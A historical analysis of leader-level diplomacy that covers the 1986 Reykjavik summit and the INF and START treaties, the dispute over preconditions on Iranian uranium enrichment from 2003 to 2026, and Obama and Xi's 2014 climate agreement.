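On 15 September 1986, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to suggest "a quick one-on-one meeting" in Iceland or London. The leaders would agree on instructions to their officials about two or three questions, and the officials would draft agreements for Gorbachev to sign in the United States. He wanted to use a summit-first meeting, which was held in Reykjavik, to prepare for an agreement-first summit in Washington.

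Reagan had his own precondition. On 22 September Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner council, that Reagan would come if Moscow released 25 dissidents and Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist it had accused of spying. Gorbachev accepted, according to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a collection of documents from both governments. The demand concerned particular people, so Washington could easily see whether Moscow had met it. Gorbachev's acceptance showed that he wanted the meeting badly, but not whether he and Reagan could agree on missiles.

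### What each side brought to Reykjavik

Soviet officials prepared for a breakthrough. On 4 October Gorbachev told them to put cuts in long-range weapons first and to take American interests into account. Four days later he told the Politburo he was ready to make concessions on intermediate-range missiles and to leave British and French nuclear weapons out of the count.

The Americans prepared for a planning session. Shultz advised Reagan to seek progress but no agreements. A National Security Council memo called Gorbachev "coy" about a summit in the United States and suggested that Reagan "smoke him out". In its briefing book, the State Department hoped at best for a ceiling on ballistic missile warheads somewhere between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. Outside the government, Weinrod and Tsypkin (1986) wrote that Gorbachev's attractive packaging yielded "nothing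 of substance" in *The Dangers of Overselling the Mini-Summit*, a Heritage Foundation paper published that week.

On the morning of 11 October Gorbachev handed Reagan a draft directive to their foreign ministers. It proposed halving long-range weapons, eliminating both countries' intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and promising not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. During those years, both sides would test the space-based parts of missile defences only in laboratories. Gorbachev presented these proposals as one package. As with Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal in 1955, the leaders began discussing the package before the other side had time to study it, although this time officials could do so overnight.

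### The working group

Reagan suggested that experts meet at eight that evening and report in the morning. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser who had served in government since the Second World War, led the American group on weapons. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, led the Soviet group, which made it harder for the military to complain later that diplomats had given away its missiles without consulting it.

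The Soviet minutes, the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), record that Nitze first proposed limiting each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and heavy bombers combined, and to 6,000 warheads and cruise missiles on them. Akhromeyev wanted each side to halve every category of weapon it had. By his figures, this would leave the United States with about 510 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union with about 700, and the Americans refused to accept unequal totals.

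During a break, Akhromeyev reported to his superiors and came back with an offer of equal totals. The group then accepted 1,600 and 6,000 as the basis for further work. Because Gorbachev was in the same city, a change of instructions that could have taken months in Geneva took part of a night.

Akhromeyev also proposed that a heavy bomber carrying only bombs and short-range missiles should count as one launcher and one warhead, however many bombs it had on board. Under this rule, 100 bombers with 16 bombs each would carry 1,600 weapons but use up only 100 of the 6,000 warheads allowed. The rule favoured the United States, which relied more on bombers.

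This idea did not come from the leaders. Edward Rowny, another American negotiator, told an interviewer for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that he had discussed the solution with Soviet officials in September and was pleasantly surprised to hear it from Akhromeyev. Rowny may emphasize his own role, but his account suggests that some of the night's quick progress depended on earlier, slower talks.

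The group could not agree on how to check cruise missiles at sea, because nuclear and conventional ones used identical launchers. Nitze suggested that each side declare how many nuclear ones it planned to have. Akhromeyev wanted binding limits and inspections of ships. The group left intermediate-range missiles in Asia to the leaders and made no progress on missile defence. Georgy Arbatov, an adviser in the Soviet delegation, said that cutting missiles while the Americans developed a shield would require "an exceptional degree of trust".

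Savranskaya and Blanton criticise the Americans, as Akhromeyev did at the time, for largely ignoring Gorbachev's new proposals that night and working from their own plan of January 1986. The criticism is a fair description of how the Americans negotiated, but the figures from the January plan were the most durable result of the weekend.

### The leaders' last day

During the night Nitze had objected to any deal that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe but left some in Asia. Reagan repeated the objection on Sunday morning, according to the American record published by the National Security Archive. Gorbachev then offered terms under which the Soviet Union would keep 100 warheads on such missiles in Asia and the United States could keep 100 on its own territory. Reagan accepted. Neither side would have any intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

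In the afternoon the two sides exchanged texts covering the next ten years. Both sides proposed to halve long-range weapons in the first five years. For the second five, the Americans proposed to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles, and the Soviets proposed to eliminate all strategic offensive arms. Unlike the American proposal, the Soviet one included bombers and their cruise missiles, in which the United States was ahead.

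The leaders tried to resolve this themselves. Reagan said somebody had told him upstairs that the Soviets cared mainly about ballistic missiles. He then said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan proposed that their negotiators in Geneva draft an agreement for Gorbachev to sign in the United States. No official had prepared this exchange, which lasted only a few minutes.

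Gorbachev then returned to his condition on missile defence. The last American text let both sides continue the "research, development and testing" that the ABM Treaty allowed, and left negotiators in Geneva to decide what that meant. Gorbachev wanted the word "laboratories" in the text. Reagan said laboratory researchers eventually had to go outdoors to try out their results.

Each man explained why domestic politics kept him from giving way. Reagan had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and the right wing was already attacking him. Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a dummy if he reduced his missiles while the United States built a shield. Reagan finally asked for the change as a personal favour. Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle, and they left without an agreement.

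Neither leader had defined "laboratory." Gorbachev said the term could cover mock-ups and prototypes. Near the end, he said he would sign "in two minutes" if they banned research in space, which might have allowed tests on the ground, but he immediately went back to his original wording. Reagan had offered to leave the question for the Washington summit, and Gorbachev said there was no package unless they settled it. Because he would not let officials settle the definition later, the two leaders had to try to do it themselves in an afternoon, and they failed.

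### A concession that Washington never heard

On 30 October, eighteen days after the summit failed, the Politburo decided that it could accept tests in the air and on the ground as long as nobody tested in space. Gorbachev had moved a long way from his demand at the summit that testing be confined to laboratories. Savranskaya and Blanton say that he had by then largely accepted Reagan's position on research, which slightly overstates the change, because he still wanted to ban testing in space.

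Gorbachev did not tell the Americans about the new Soviet position. The Politburo wanted Washington to say first what it meant by "laboratory", but the Pentagon was trying to prevent that discussion. Nitze had proposed negotiating a list of what the ABM Treaty permitted. Fred Ikle, the Pentagon's policy chief, listed this among the "dangerous proposals" in a memo to Weinberger (Ikle, in *Post-Reykjavik Instructions to the NST Negotiators*). Shultz had instructions not to make the treaty more restrictive, so he would not discuss the details when he met Shevardnadze in Vienna in November. Shevardnadze never revealed the new position, according to Hunt and Reynolds.

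Officials on both sides later looked for a technical compromise. The Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested to Nitze that they set numerical thresholds, for example for lasers, and allow research below them. Officials do this kind of work better than leaders, but the American officials had no mandate to do it in the autumn of 1986.

### February 1987: the package comes apart

Gorbachev's package made every cut depend on limiting SDI, so Reagan's refusal to limit it blocked even the cuts that both men wanted. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote on 25 February 1987 that the package "only ties our hands", because the Americans could treat it as a final offer and blame Moscow for the deadlock.

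The Politburo discussed the problem the next day. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested taking the SS-20s, the main Soviet intermediate-range missiles, out of the package, although he called this "a step backwards" (National Security Archive, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, 1987). Later that month, Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but he kept the condition for long-range weapons.

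Several things made the condition easier to drop. Soviet scientists had told Gorbachev that extra warheads and decoys could cheaply defeat a missile shield, if one were ever built. In November 1986 the Democrats won control of the Senate and enlarged their majority in the House, so Congress might limit spending on SDI without any Soviet concession. Reagan was also in trouble over the Iran-Contra affair, in which his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Yakovlev saw an opportunity in Reagan's need for a success abroad.

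Officials did most of the remaining work, but their instructions sometimes hindered them. In April Gorbachev proposed to Shultz that they also eliminate shorter-range missiles, those with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union had deployed about 160 of these and the United States none. Shultz's instructions required him to argue that the United States should have the right to build some, and Gorbachev replied that the aim was to eliminate them.

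In July the Politburo agreed to eliminate both classes of missile everywhere, including the 100 warheads in Asia that the leaders had allowed in Reykjavik. In August Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed to eliminate West Germany's 72 Pershing 1A missiles, which carried American warheads, as well. In September Shultz and Shevardnadze announced an agreement in principle and planned to decide in October when to hold the summit.

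### One week in October

On 23 October Gorbachev refused to set a date for the summit, which Shultz had come to Moscow expecting to get. The treaty was nearly finished, and Shevardnadze thought a draft would take two or three more weeks. But Shultz told reporters that Gorbachev would not feel "comfortable" coming to the United States unless Reagan moved on SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Sticking Point Delays U.S.-Soviet Summit*.

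Gorbachev's demand was milder than in Reykjavik. According to the Soviet minutes of the meeting, he offered either ten years of compliance with the ABM Treaty as both sides had understood it before 1983, or a list of devices, with technical limits, that each side could put in space during those ten years. Shultz asked careful questions and promised only to report the answers to Reagan (University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Minutes of a Conversation* (1987)).

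Gorbachev changed his mind within days, although the Americans offered nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Discounts Summit-Pact Link* reported that the US ambassador, Jack Matlock, had no authority to present a new position when he met Shevardnadze to arrange a new visit. On 30 October Shevardnadze brought Reagan a letter accepting a summit that would begin on 7 December.

Gorbachev's threat to refuse a meeting failed because he would have lost at least as much as Reagan by carrying it out. He wanted the treaty, and by October this was widely known. Refusing to meet puts pressure on the other side only if that side believes the refusal might last.

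Once the summit date was public, both sides had to hurry. Rowny recalled that 36 issues were still open in late October and that Soviet negotiators used the approaching summit to make new demands. Like critics of Nixon's Moscow summit, he complained that a leader with a date to keep can no longer choose to wait. This time, though, the leaders had agreed on the main terms, and officials finished the text before the ceremony.

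### What the treaty required

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the June 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The 2,692 missiles carried only about five per cent of the two countries' nuclear weapons, but the treaty was the first to eliminate a whole class of them.

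The rules for checking compliance were also new. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, and inspectors visited the sites to check the lists and watch the missiles being destroyed. After that each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. For up to 13 years inspectors could also live outside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and check what came out of the gates.

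Soviet negotiators had offered even more intrusive inspections during 1987, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Gorbachev's willingness to open military sites removed a decades-old obstacle to arms control. Officials still needed months to turn that willingness into lists, quotas and rules about who could inspect which trucks.

The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew. Washington accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The treaty's 13-year inspection period had ended in 2001, so neither government could use inspections to settle the dispute.

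### What survived from Reykjavik

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, kept many of the understandings on long-range weapons. The table compares what the two sides discussed in Iceland with what they later signed.

| Subject | Reykjavik, October 1986 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles in Europe | None | None (INF Treaty) |
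| Intermediate-range warheads elsewhere | 100 on each side | None (INF Treaty) |
| Long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 on each side | 1,600 (START) |
| Warheads on them | 6,000 on each side | 6,000 under START's counting rules |
| Limit on ballistic missile warheads | The US proposed 4,500; no agreement | 4,900 (START) |
| Bomber without long-range cruise missiles | Akhromeyev proposed counting it as one warhead | One warhead (START) |
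| Nuclear cruise missiles at sea | No agreement on how to check them | Separate declarations, with a limit of 880 |
| Abolition of all nuclear weapons | The leaders agreed aloud, but the package failed | Neither side pursued it |
| Tests of missile defences | No agreement | No agreement |

Most of the items that lasted came from the night session and the leaders' exchange on Sunday morning. The leaders improvised the most ambitious idea that afternoon, and it disappeared almost immediately.

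The last row shows what became of Gorbachev's condition. In Washington the leaders told their negotiators to work out a promise to observe the ABM Treaty while doing the research, development and testing it permitted. Gorbachev had rejected nearly the same words in Reykjavik. Asked whether the new wording resolved the dispute or postponed it, Reagan said, "It resolves it." The Harvard Crimson (1987) reported that Shultz saw no sign that Moscow had given up the link between SDI and long-range weapons. Shultz was right, but Moscow gave up that link too in September 1989, while reserving the right to leave START if the United States broke the ABM Treaty.

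### Did Reykjavik matter?

Reykjavik is good evidence that leaders can break a deadlock. Negotiators had spent well over a year in Geneva without a result, and in two days the leaders and the officials with them settled the outline of one treaty and the main figures of another. *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union*, edited by Wilson as part of the State Department's historical series, says that the leaders "propelled" both negotiations.

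The meeting broke the deadlock over missiles but not the one over SDI. Gorbachev could give up missiles without Reagan's permission, and the meeting gave him an occasion to do it and let him see the American response within hours. A deal on SDI would have required Reagan to concede something, and six more hours of talks between the leaders on the second day did not resolve it. Gorbachev had decided on most of his concessions before he left Moscow. In principle he could have sent them to Geneva by telegram, though American officials who had dismissed his January plan as propaganda might have dismissed the telegram too.

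Reagan is accused of recklessness because on Sunday afternoon he offered, without consulting the allies or his own military chiefs, to abolish the weapons on which NATO's defence depended. Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David a month later and got him to reaffirm nuclear deterrence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that eliminating ballistic missiles alone would require much more spending on conventional forces. American officials could not agree afterwards on what Reagan had discussed. Nitze and his colleague James Timbie had to remind Shultz that the Soviets "did not agree in Reykjavik to the elimination of all ballistic missiles" (Nitze and Timbie, in *Alternative to Elimination of Ballistic Missiles*).

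This is a fair criticism of how the leaders worked, but the damage was small because they signed nothing. Even if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's wording on SDI, negotiators would have had to draft a treaty and the Senate would have had to approve it. The Senate did not approve the far more modest INF Treaty until May 1988. The main danger was that a public promise of abolition might have collapsed within months and prevented the agreements that were achievable.

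It is harder to know whether Soviet policy would have changed anyway, because several influences on it did not depend on a summit. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons before he met Reagan. He untied the package four months after Reykjavik, following a debate in Moscow, for reasons that included Soviet finances and American domestic politics. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to retire about 150 senior officers, some of whom might have resisted the treaty.

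The summits probably influenced the timing and the terms more than the direction. On the flight home from Iceland, Gorbachev told his aides that he was more optimistic than before. He had learned firsthand that Reagan wanted fewer nuclear weapons but would not trade SDI for them, which made a separate missile treaty the obvious thing to try. Reagan had only about two years left in office, and START was not signed until 1991, under his successor.

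## The demand that Iran stop enriching uranium before talks, 2003 to 2015

After Reykjavik, Gorbachev took four months to stop tying a treaty on intermediate-range missiles to SDI. The United States had refused to join talks with Iran until Iran stopped enriching uranium, and it took almost three years to drop that condition. In 2015, the two countries and five other powers reached a 159-page technical agreement, although no American president had met an Iranian leader.

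Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily. The usual method is to spin uranium gas in centrifuges, and the same centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

### The suspension of 2003 to 2005

In February 2003 Iran showed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, two enrichment plants at Natanz that it had not declared. Iran had installed over 100 centrifuge casings in the smaller plant and planned more than 50,000 centrifuges for the larger one, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

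Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment from 10 November 2003, but the two sides soon disagreed about what the suspension covered. Iran said it had never promised to stop producing the gas that goes into centrifuges. In June 2004 it announced that it would resume assembling centrifuges, and the IAEA reported that by October it had 1,274 assembled rotors at Natanz.

The Paris Agreement of November 2004 closed these gaps by listing each suspended activity. The text, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*, calls the suspension voluntary and "not a legal obligation", and ties it to continuing negotiations. In return, the Europeans offered Iran more than a meeting. They promised to resume trade talks and to support its application to join the World Trade Organization.

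Iran was to give "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful, but the negotiators had left open the hardest question, whether it could still enrich uranium. The Europeans took the guarantees to mean no enrichment at all, while Iran offered only to limit it. One Iranian proposal would have started with about 3,000 centrifuges. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, won Iran's presidential election in June 2005, and on 1 August Iran told the IAEA that it would restart its plant for making uranium gas. It received the Europeans' detailed offer four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Restarts Uranium Conversion*.

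The suspension kept Iran from enriching uranium for more than two years. It may also have put the Europeans in less of a hurry, since every month of talks delayed Iran's programme and required little of them.

### The American offer of 2006

Iran began enrichment tests in February 2006. By April it was running one cascade of 164 linked centrifuges and building two more, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006).

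On 31 May, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice offered to have the United States join the European talks "as soon as Iran fully and verifiably suspends" enrichment (*US Offers Negotiations if Iran Suspends Nuclear Enrichment*, Democracy Now!). *A new US bid to contain Iran*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the offer followed weeks of debate inside the Bush administration. Rice denied that it was a concession and said that American participation would give the existing negotiations more weight (*NBC’s Nightly News Interview with U.S. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice*, Iran Watch).

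Iran's government called the offer propaganda. Its foreign minister then said Iran would talk but would not give up enrichment. Dawn reported that Iran resumed feeding gas into its cascade on the day the European Union's foreign policy chief brought a package of incentives to Tehran.

Asking for a suspension first was reasonable because Iran had hidden much of its nuclear work for almost two decades and could keep building while it talked. Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's negotiations with the Europeans from 2003 to 2005, later said that Iran had installed equipment at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan during those talks. The IAEA's governing board had already asked for a suspension, and in July 2006 the UN Security Council made it a legal obligation.

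Iran, though, would have had to give up its main bargaining chip just to start talks meant to make it stop enriching permanently. It had tried suspension once, and the Europeans had still not accepted any enrichment. The demand was also public, and as in the earlier invented example, that could make it too damaging for even a serious government to meet.

### What the inspectors counted

The table uses the two IAEA reports already mentioned, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2007), and IAEA reports from February 2009, November 2009, November 2010 and November 2013. The weights are running totals of the uranium gas Iran had enriched up to 5 per cent, the level for power stations. The estimate of working centrifuges in 2013 comes from The Iran Primer's *UN Report*.

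| Date | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges enriching | Gas produced to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | Over 100 casings | None | None |
| April 2006 | 164 | 164 | Test amounts |
| November 2007 | 2,952 | 2,952 | No total reported |
| February 2009 | 5,537 | 3,936 | 839 kg (by November 2008) |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 1,763 kg |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | Up to 4,816 | 3,135 kg |
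| November 2013 | 19,138 | About 10,000 | 10,357 kg |

The 2006 figures leave out small test groups, and the 2013 total covers only the main plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iran still held 7,154 kg of the gas it had produced by November 2013 and had processed the rest further.

Iran had also begun enriching some uranium to 20 per cent in February 2010, and in November 2013 it held about 196 kg of it as gas. The Iran Primer explains that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant has to remove 965 of the other atoms to raise that share to 20 per cent, but only about 27 more to raise it to 90 per cent.

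### The campaign dispute over preconditions

In July 2007 a questioner at a Democratic primary debate asked the candidates whether they would meet the leaders of Iran, North Korea and three other hostile countries, without preconditions, in their first year as president. Barack Obama said he would. He argued that refusing to talk did not punish these governments, and pointed out that Kennedy and Reagan had talked to the Soviet Union.

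Hillary Clinton would not make that promise. She wanted envoys to first find out what the other side intended, so that a hostile leader could not use the president for propaganda. She later called Obama's answer irresponsible and naive.

Obama then put more emphasis on preparation and added that Ahmadinejad might be the wrong person to meet because he was not the most powerful man in Iran. In the September 2008 debate with John McCain, he said isolation had failed, since Iran had gone from zero centrifuges to 4,000, a roughly accurate figure.

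Obama and McCain both claimed Henry Kissinger's support. Kissinger favoured talks with Iran without preconditions, but led by the secretary of state, not the president. He thus separated the question of whether to set preconditions from the question of who should attend, which the campaign had confused. McCain's objection that a meeting gives a hostile leader legitimacy is strong against a presidential visit but much weaker against sending a diplomat. Bush's condition that Iran first stop enriching uranium kept American diplomats out of the negotiations too.

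As president, Obama dropped the condition for talks between officials and never met an Iranian leader. In practice, this was closer to what Clinton, who became his secretary of state, had recommended.

### How the condition loosened

The Bush administration made the first exception to this demand in July 2008, when it sent William Burns, the State Department's third-ranking official, to join the other powers at a meeting with Iran in Geneva. The White House said he would attend only once and would listen, not negotiate. The powers had also proposed a smaller first step, in which Iran would add no centrifuges for six weeks and they would seek no new sanctions, but Iran did not accept it.

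In April 2009 the Obama administration announced that American officials would participate fully in the talks from then on. Iran did not have to suspend anything first, although the Security Council's demand remained in force. That October, Iranian negotiators agreed in principle to send most of their enriched uranium abroad in exchange for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The deal collapsed after Iranian politicians attacked it.

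The American position on enrichment itself changed in a back channel. Oman's ruler, Sultan Qaboos, offered to host secret talks, and in July 2012 Jake Sullivan, then an aide to Clinton, flew to Muscat with a White House official to meet the Iranians. The meeting achieved little. Burns led a larger team there in March 2013 and told the Iranians that Washington would consider letting them keep an enrichment programme if they accepted strict limits and inspections.

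The secret talks sped up after Rouhani became Iran's president in August 2013. The White House offered a brief encounter between the two presidents at the United Nations in September, but the Iranians declined, saying it was too complicated. Obama and Rouhani spoke by phone a few days later. By November, American and Iranian officials had drafted much of an agreement, which they then took to the other powers. France objected to parts of the draft, and the negotiators had to tighten it.

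### The agreements of 2013 and 2015

Under the interim agreement of 24 November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent, promised to get rid of its uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, and froze most other expansion of its nuclear programme. It received limited sanctions relief and could go on enriching up to 5 per cent. Both sides accepted that a final agreement would include some enrichment. After years of refusing to suspend all enrichment as a condition for talks, Iran thus agreed to a partial suspension in exchange for benefits.

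The interim agreement stopped Iran's most dangerous nuclear work but did not end enrichment altogether. A year later, Iran had diluted or converted all its uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, but its stock of gas enriched to a lower level had grown to 8,290 kg, according to the IAEA (2014).

The final agreement took another 20 months. In early 2015 Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, joined the talks opposite Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Both understood the technology and had the authority to bargain over it, a combination that Asia Society finds missing in the AI talks. James Timbie, who had advised Shultz after Reykjavik, worked on the technical terms.

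The agreement of 14 July 2015 let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years it could enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors would check the work from the uranium mines onwards. In return, the other powers lifted their main nuclear sanctions in January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps.

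### Why Iran agreed

Dropping the condition was not enough to produce an agreement. The United States joined the talks without it in April 2009, but Iran signed nothing for four and a half years. Iran also installed centrifuges faster after the change, at about 240 a month between February 2009 and November 2013, compared with about 160 a month between April 2006 and February 2009. This may be partly because it had become better at making them.

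Meeting the condition had not been enough either, since Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in 2003 and the Europeans still failed to reach a final agreement with it. In both periods the unresolved dispute was whether Iran could keep enriching under a final agreement. The American offer in Oman probably mattered more than the 2009 decision to attend talks, although American officials could hardly have made the offer while they were refusing to negotiate.

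Supporters of sanctions also have a good case. In 2012 the United States penalised foreign banks that handled Iran's oil payments, and the European Union stopped buying its oil. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. Trend (2013) reported that Rouhani came to office promising to end the nuclear dispute to get the sanctions lifted.

Iran kept adding centrifuges even under the heaviest sanctions. It installed nearly 700 advanced ones in early 2013, according to The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report*. Sanctions gave Iran a reason to want an agreement, but there was no sign that they would make it accept zero enrichment.

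The election coincided with the sharpest change in Iran's behaviour. In the three months after Rouhani took office, Iran added only four centrifuges to its main plants. But Nelson (2013) points out that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would have had to approve the slowdown. Khamenei had also allowed the Oman talks to begin while Ahmadinejad was still president. The election probably determined how quickly Iran moved and who represented it, but Khamenei had already decided to try negotiating.

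Iran most likely accepted an agreement because it wanted relief from sanctions and Washington had stopped insisting on zero enrichment. Rouhani then probably helped the two sides reach the agreement sooner. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because all three changes came within about two years.

The clearest harm from the precondition was lost time. Iran had 164 centrifuges enriching when Rice set it, and more than 5,500 installed shortly before Obama dropped it. It is less clear that the precondition lost the West a better agreement in 2005. Iran was then proposing to start with 3,000 centrifuges, but only as a first stage towards an industrial plant, and the 2015 agreement had much stronger inspections.

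### Withdrawal and war

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, less than three years after officials concluded it, and restored sanctions. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. A meeting between Obama and Rouhani would not have resolved either objection. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after the withdrawal, then began to exceed them, and from 2021 it enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

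Five rounds of new talks in 2025 stalled over whether Iran could enrich at all. Israel then attacked Iran in June, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran later said it had halted enrichment, according to Reuters' *Iran insists on right to enrichment, ready for confidence-building*, but it refused to give up the right to resume.

Indirect US-Iran talks in Geneva ended on 26 February 2026 without a deal. KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026) reported that Oman's foreign minister said technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week. Two days after the Geneva talks ended, Israel and the United States attacked Iran. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April, and in June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the August deadline.

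Iran now sets conditions of its own. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in an interview reported on 6 December that the United States could earn Iran's trust by either meeting seven Iranian demands or taking confidence-building steps that would allow technical talks on those demands (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

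## Obama and Xi on climate and commercial hacking, 2014 to 2015

Barack Obama met Xi Jinping often, and officials prepared the main results of two of those meetings in advance. In Beijing in November 2014, Obama and Xi announced targets for their countries' greenhouse gas emissions. In Washington in September 2015, they promised that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking in order to help its companies. Officials worked on the climate targets for about nine months, but they agreed on the outline of the hacking commitment in four days, while Washington was threatening sanctions.

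### From Copenhagen to Sunnylands

Obama's first climate deal with China was improvised. On the last day of the UN conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, he went looking for the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, and walked unannounced into Wen's meeting with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. According to *Todd Stern* (2019), a Georgetown University interview with Obama's climate envoy, the leaders argued for up to an hour while their aides looked for wording. China accepted an international review of developing countries' emissions reports and a formal UN record of their pledges, both of which it had always refused.

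That conversation saved the Copenhagen Accord, but the full conference refused to adopt it and only took note of it. Peggy Liu, who runs a clean-energy organisation in Shanghai, later said that such conferences did not suit Chinese negotiators. "We don't negotiate the commas at the event, with heads of state," she said in an article printed with Goodell's *How a deal was sealed*.

The next deal was more orderly. Obama and Xi discussed climate and cybersecurity at an informal summit at the Sunnylands estate in California in June 2013, according to Eurasia Review's *Xi Jinping’s 2015 State Visit To US*. In the weeks before the summit, Stern and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, had negotiated a short agreement on hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases used in air conditioners. Stern calls it the summit's biggest deliverable. White House officials took the agreement as a sign that China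 might go further, The Irrawaddy reported.

### Nine months of quiet talks

In January 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry asked Stern what they should do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two presidents jointly announce the emissions targets their countries would take to the Paris climate conference in 2015. Obama was due in Beijing in November for an economic summit, so officials had a date and a format for the result before they started negotiating.

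Stern doubted that China would agree, because it usually sided with other developing countries on climate, but Xie was interested when Stern called him in February. Kerry then raised the idea with Xi and other leaders, who were polite but not eager, according to Goodell. In March Obama pressed for a climate agreement in a letter to Xi that also covered North Korea and the South China Sea. Xi was still noncommittal when the two met in The Hague later that month.

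Congress was not going to pass a climate law, so Beijing had reason to ask how Obama would keep any promise he made. The American position became more convincing in June, when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed cutting emissions from power stations to 30 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. A few weeks later, American officials spent a day in Beijing with their Chinese counterparts discussing what different levels of cuts would cost. Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli and Xie told them that a deal might be possible, but not until 2015.

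Obama sent Xi a second letter in September, two pages long and focused on what they could announce in November. Later that month Zhang met Obama in New York and told him that Xi wanted to go ahead. Letters and an envoy thus gave the negotiators a clear mandate about six weeks before the summit, which the leaders' conversation in The Hague had not done.

The negotiators were also senior enough to use that mandate. Stern recalls that when he first took office, the Chinese wanted to know whether somebody in Washington might overrule him. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, helped answer that question by taking him on her first trip to Beijing and placing him high in the order of protocol. By 2014 John Podesta, one of Obama's senior advisers, was coordinating climate policy across the US government and had joined the talks. Xie handled China's climate policy at home and abroad and was vice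 chairman of the commission that writes the country's five-year plans, so his own agency would have to build the target he was negotiating into those plans. Neither government has an obvious equivalent to these negotiators for AI.

### Targets both sides already found acceptable

China did not propose numerical targets until the last week of October, when it offered to peak its carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but Chinese officials told them that the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership group, had already approved 2030. The approval made the offer credible, but it also meant the negotiators could no longer change the date.

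Podesta and Stern looked for something else that would make the deal worth a presidential announcement. The Chinese had mentioned an internal goal of getting 20 percent of their energy from non-fossil sources by 2030, and the Americans pressed them to publish it. China hesitated. The American team also could not accept the language China wanted about the different duties of rich and developing countries.

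The two sides were still negotiating as Obama prepared to leave Washington. According to Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn't* (2014), it was unclear until shortly before take-off whether there would be a joint announcement. The negotiators settled the last details the day before the summit. China agreed to publish the energy goal and to say it would try to reach its emissions peak earlier, and the text kept a distinction between developed and developing countries. Obama and Xi discussed the agreement over a long dinner and announced it the next day, 12 November, before any of it had leaked.

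The United States promised to cut its emissions 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025 and to make "best efforts" to reach 28 percent (quoted in Ward, 2014). China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that it intended to raise the non-fossil share of its energy to around 20 percent by then.

Each government could announce these goals because it already had its own reasons to pursue them. The White House's *FACT SHEET* on the announcement says that the American target was based on an analysis of what cuts existing law allowed, and that the United States expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 anyway because of its economic reforms and its campaign against air pollution. According to one study that Goodell cites, that pollution contributed to 1.2 million premature deaths in 2010.

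The goals were still demanding. The United States would have to cut emissions by 2.3 to 2.8 percent a year, roughly double its existing pace. China would have to add 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other clean generating capacity, close to the total generating capacity of the United States at the time.

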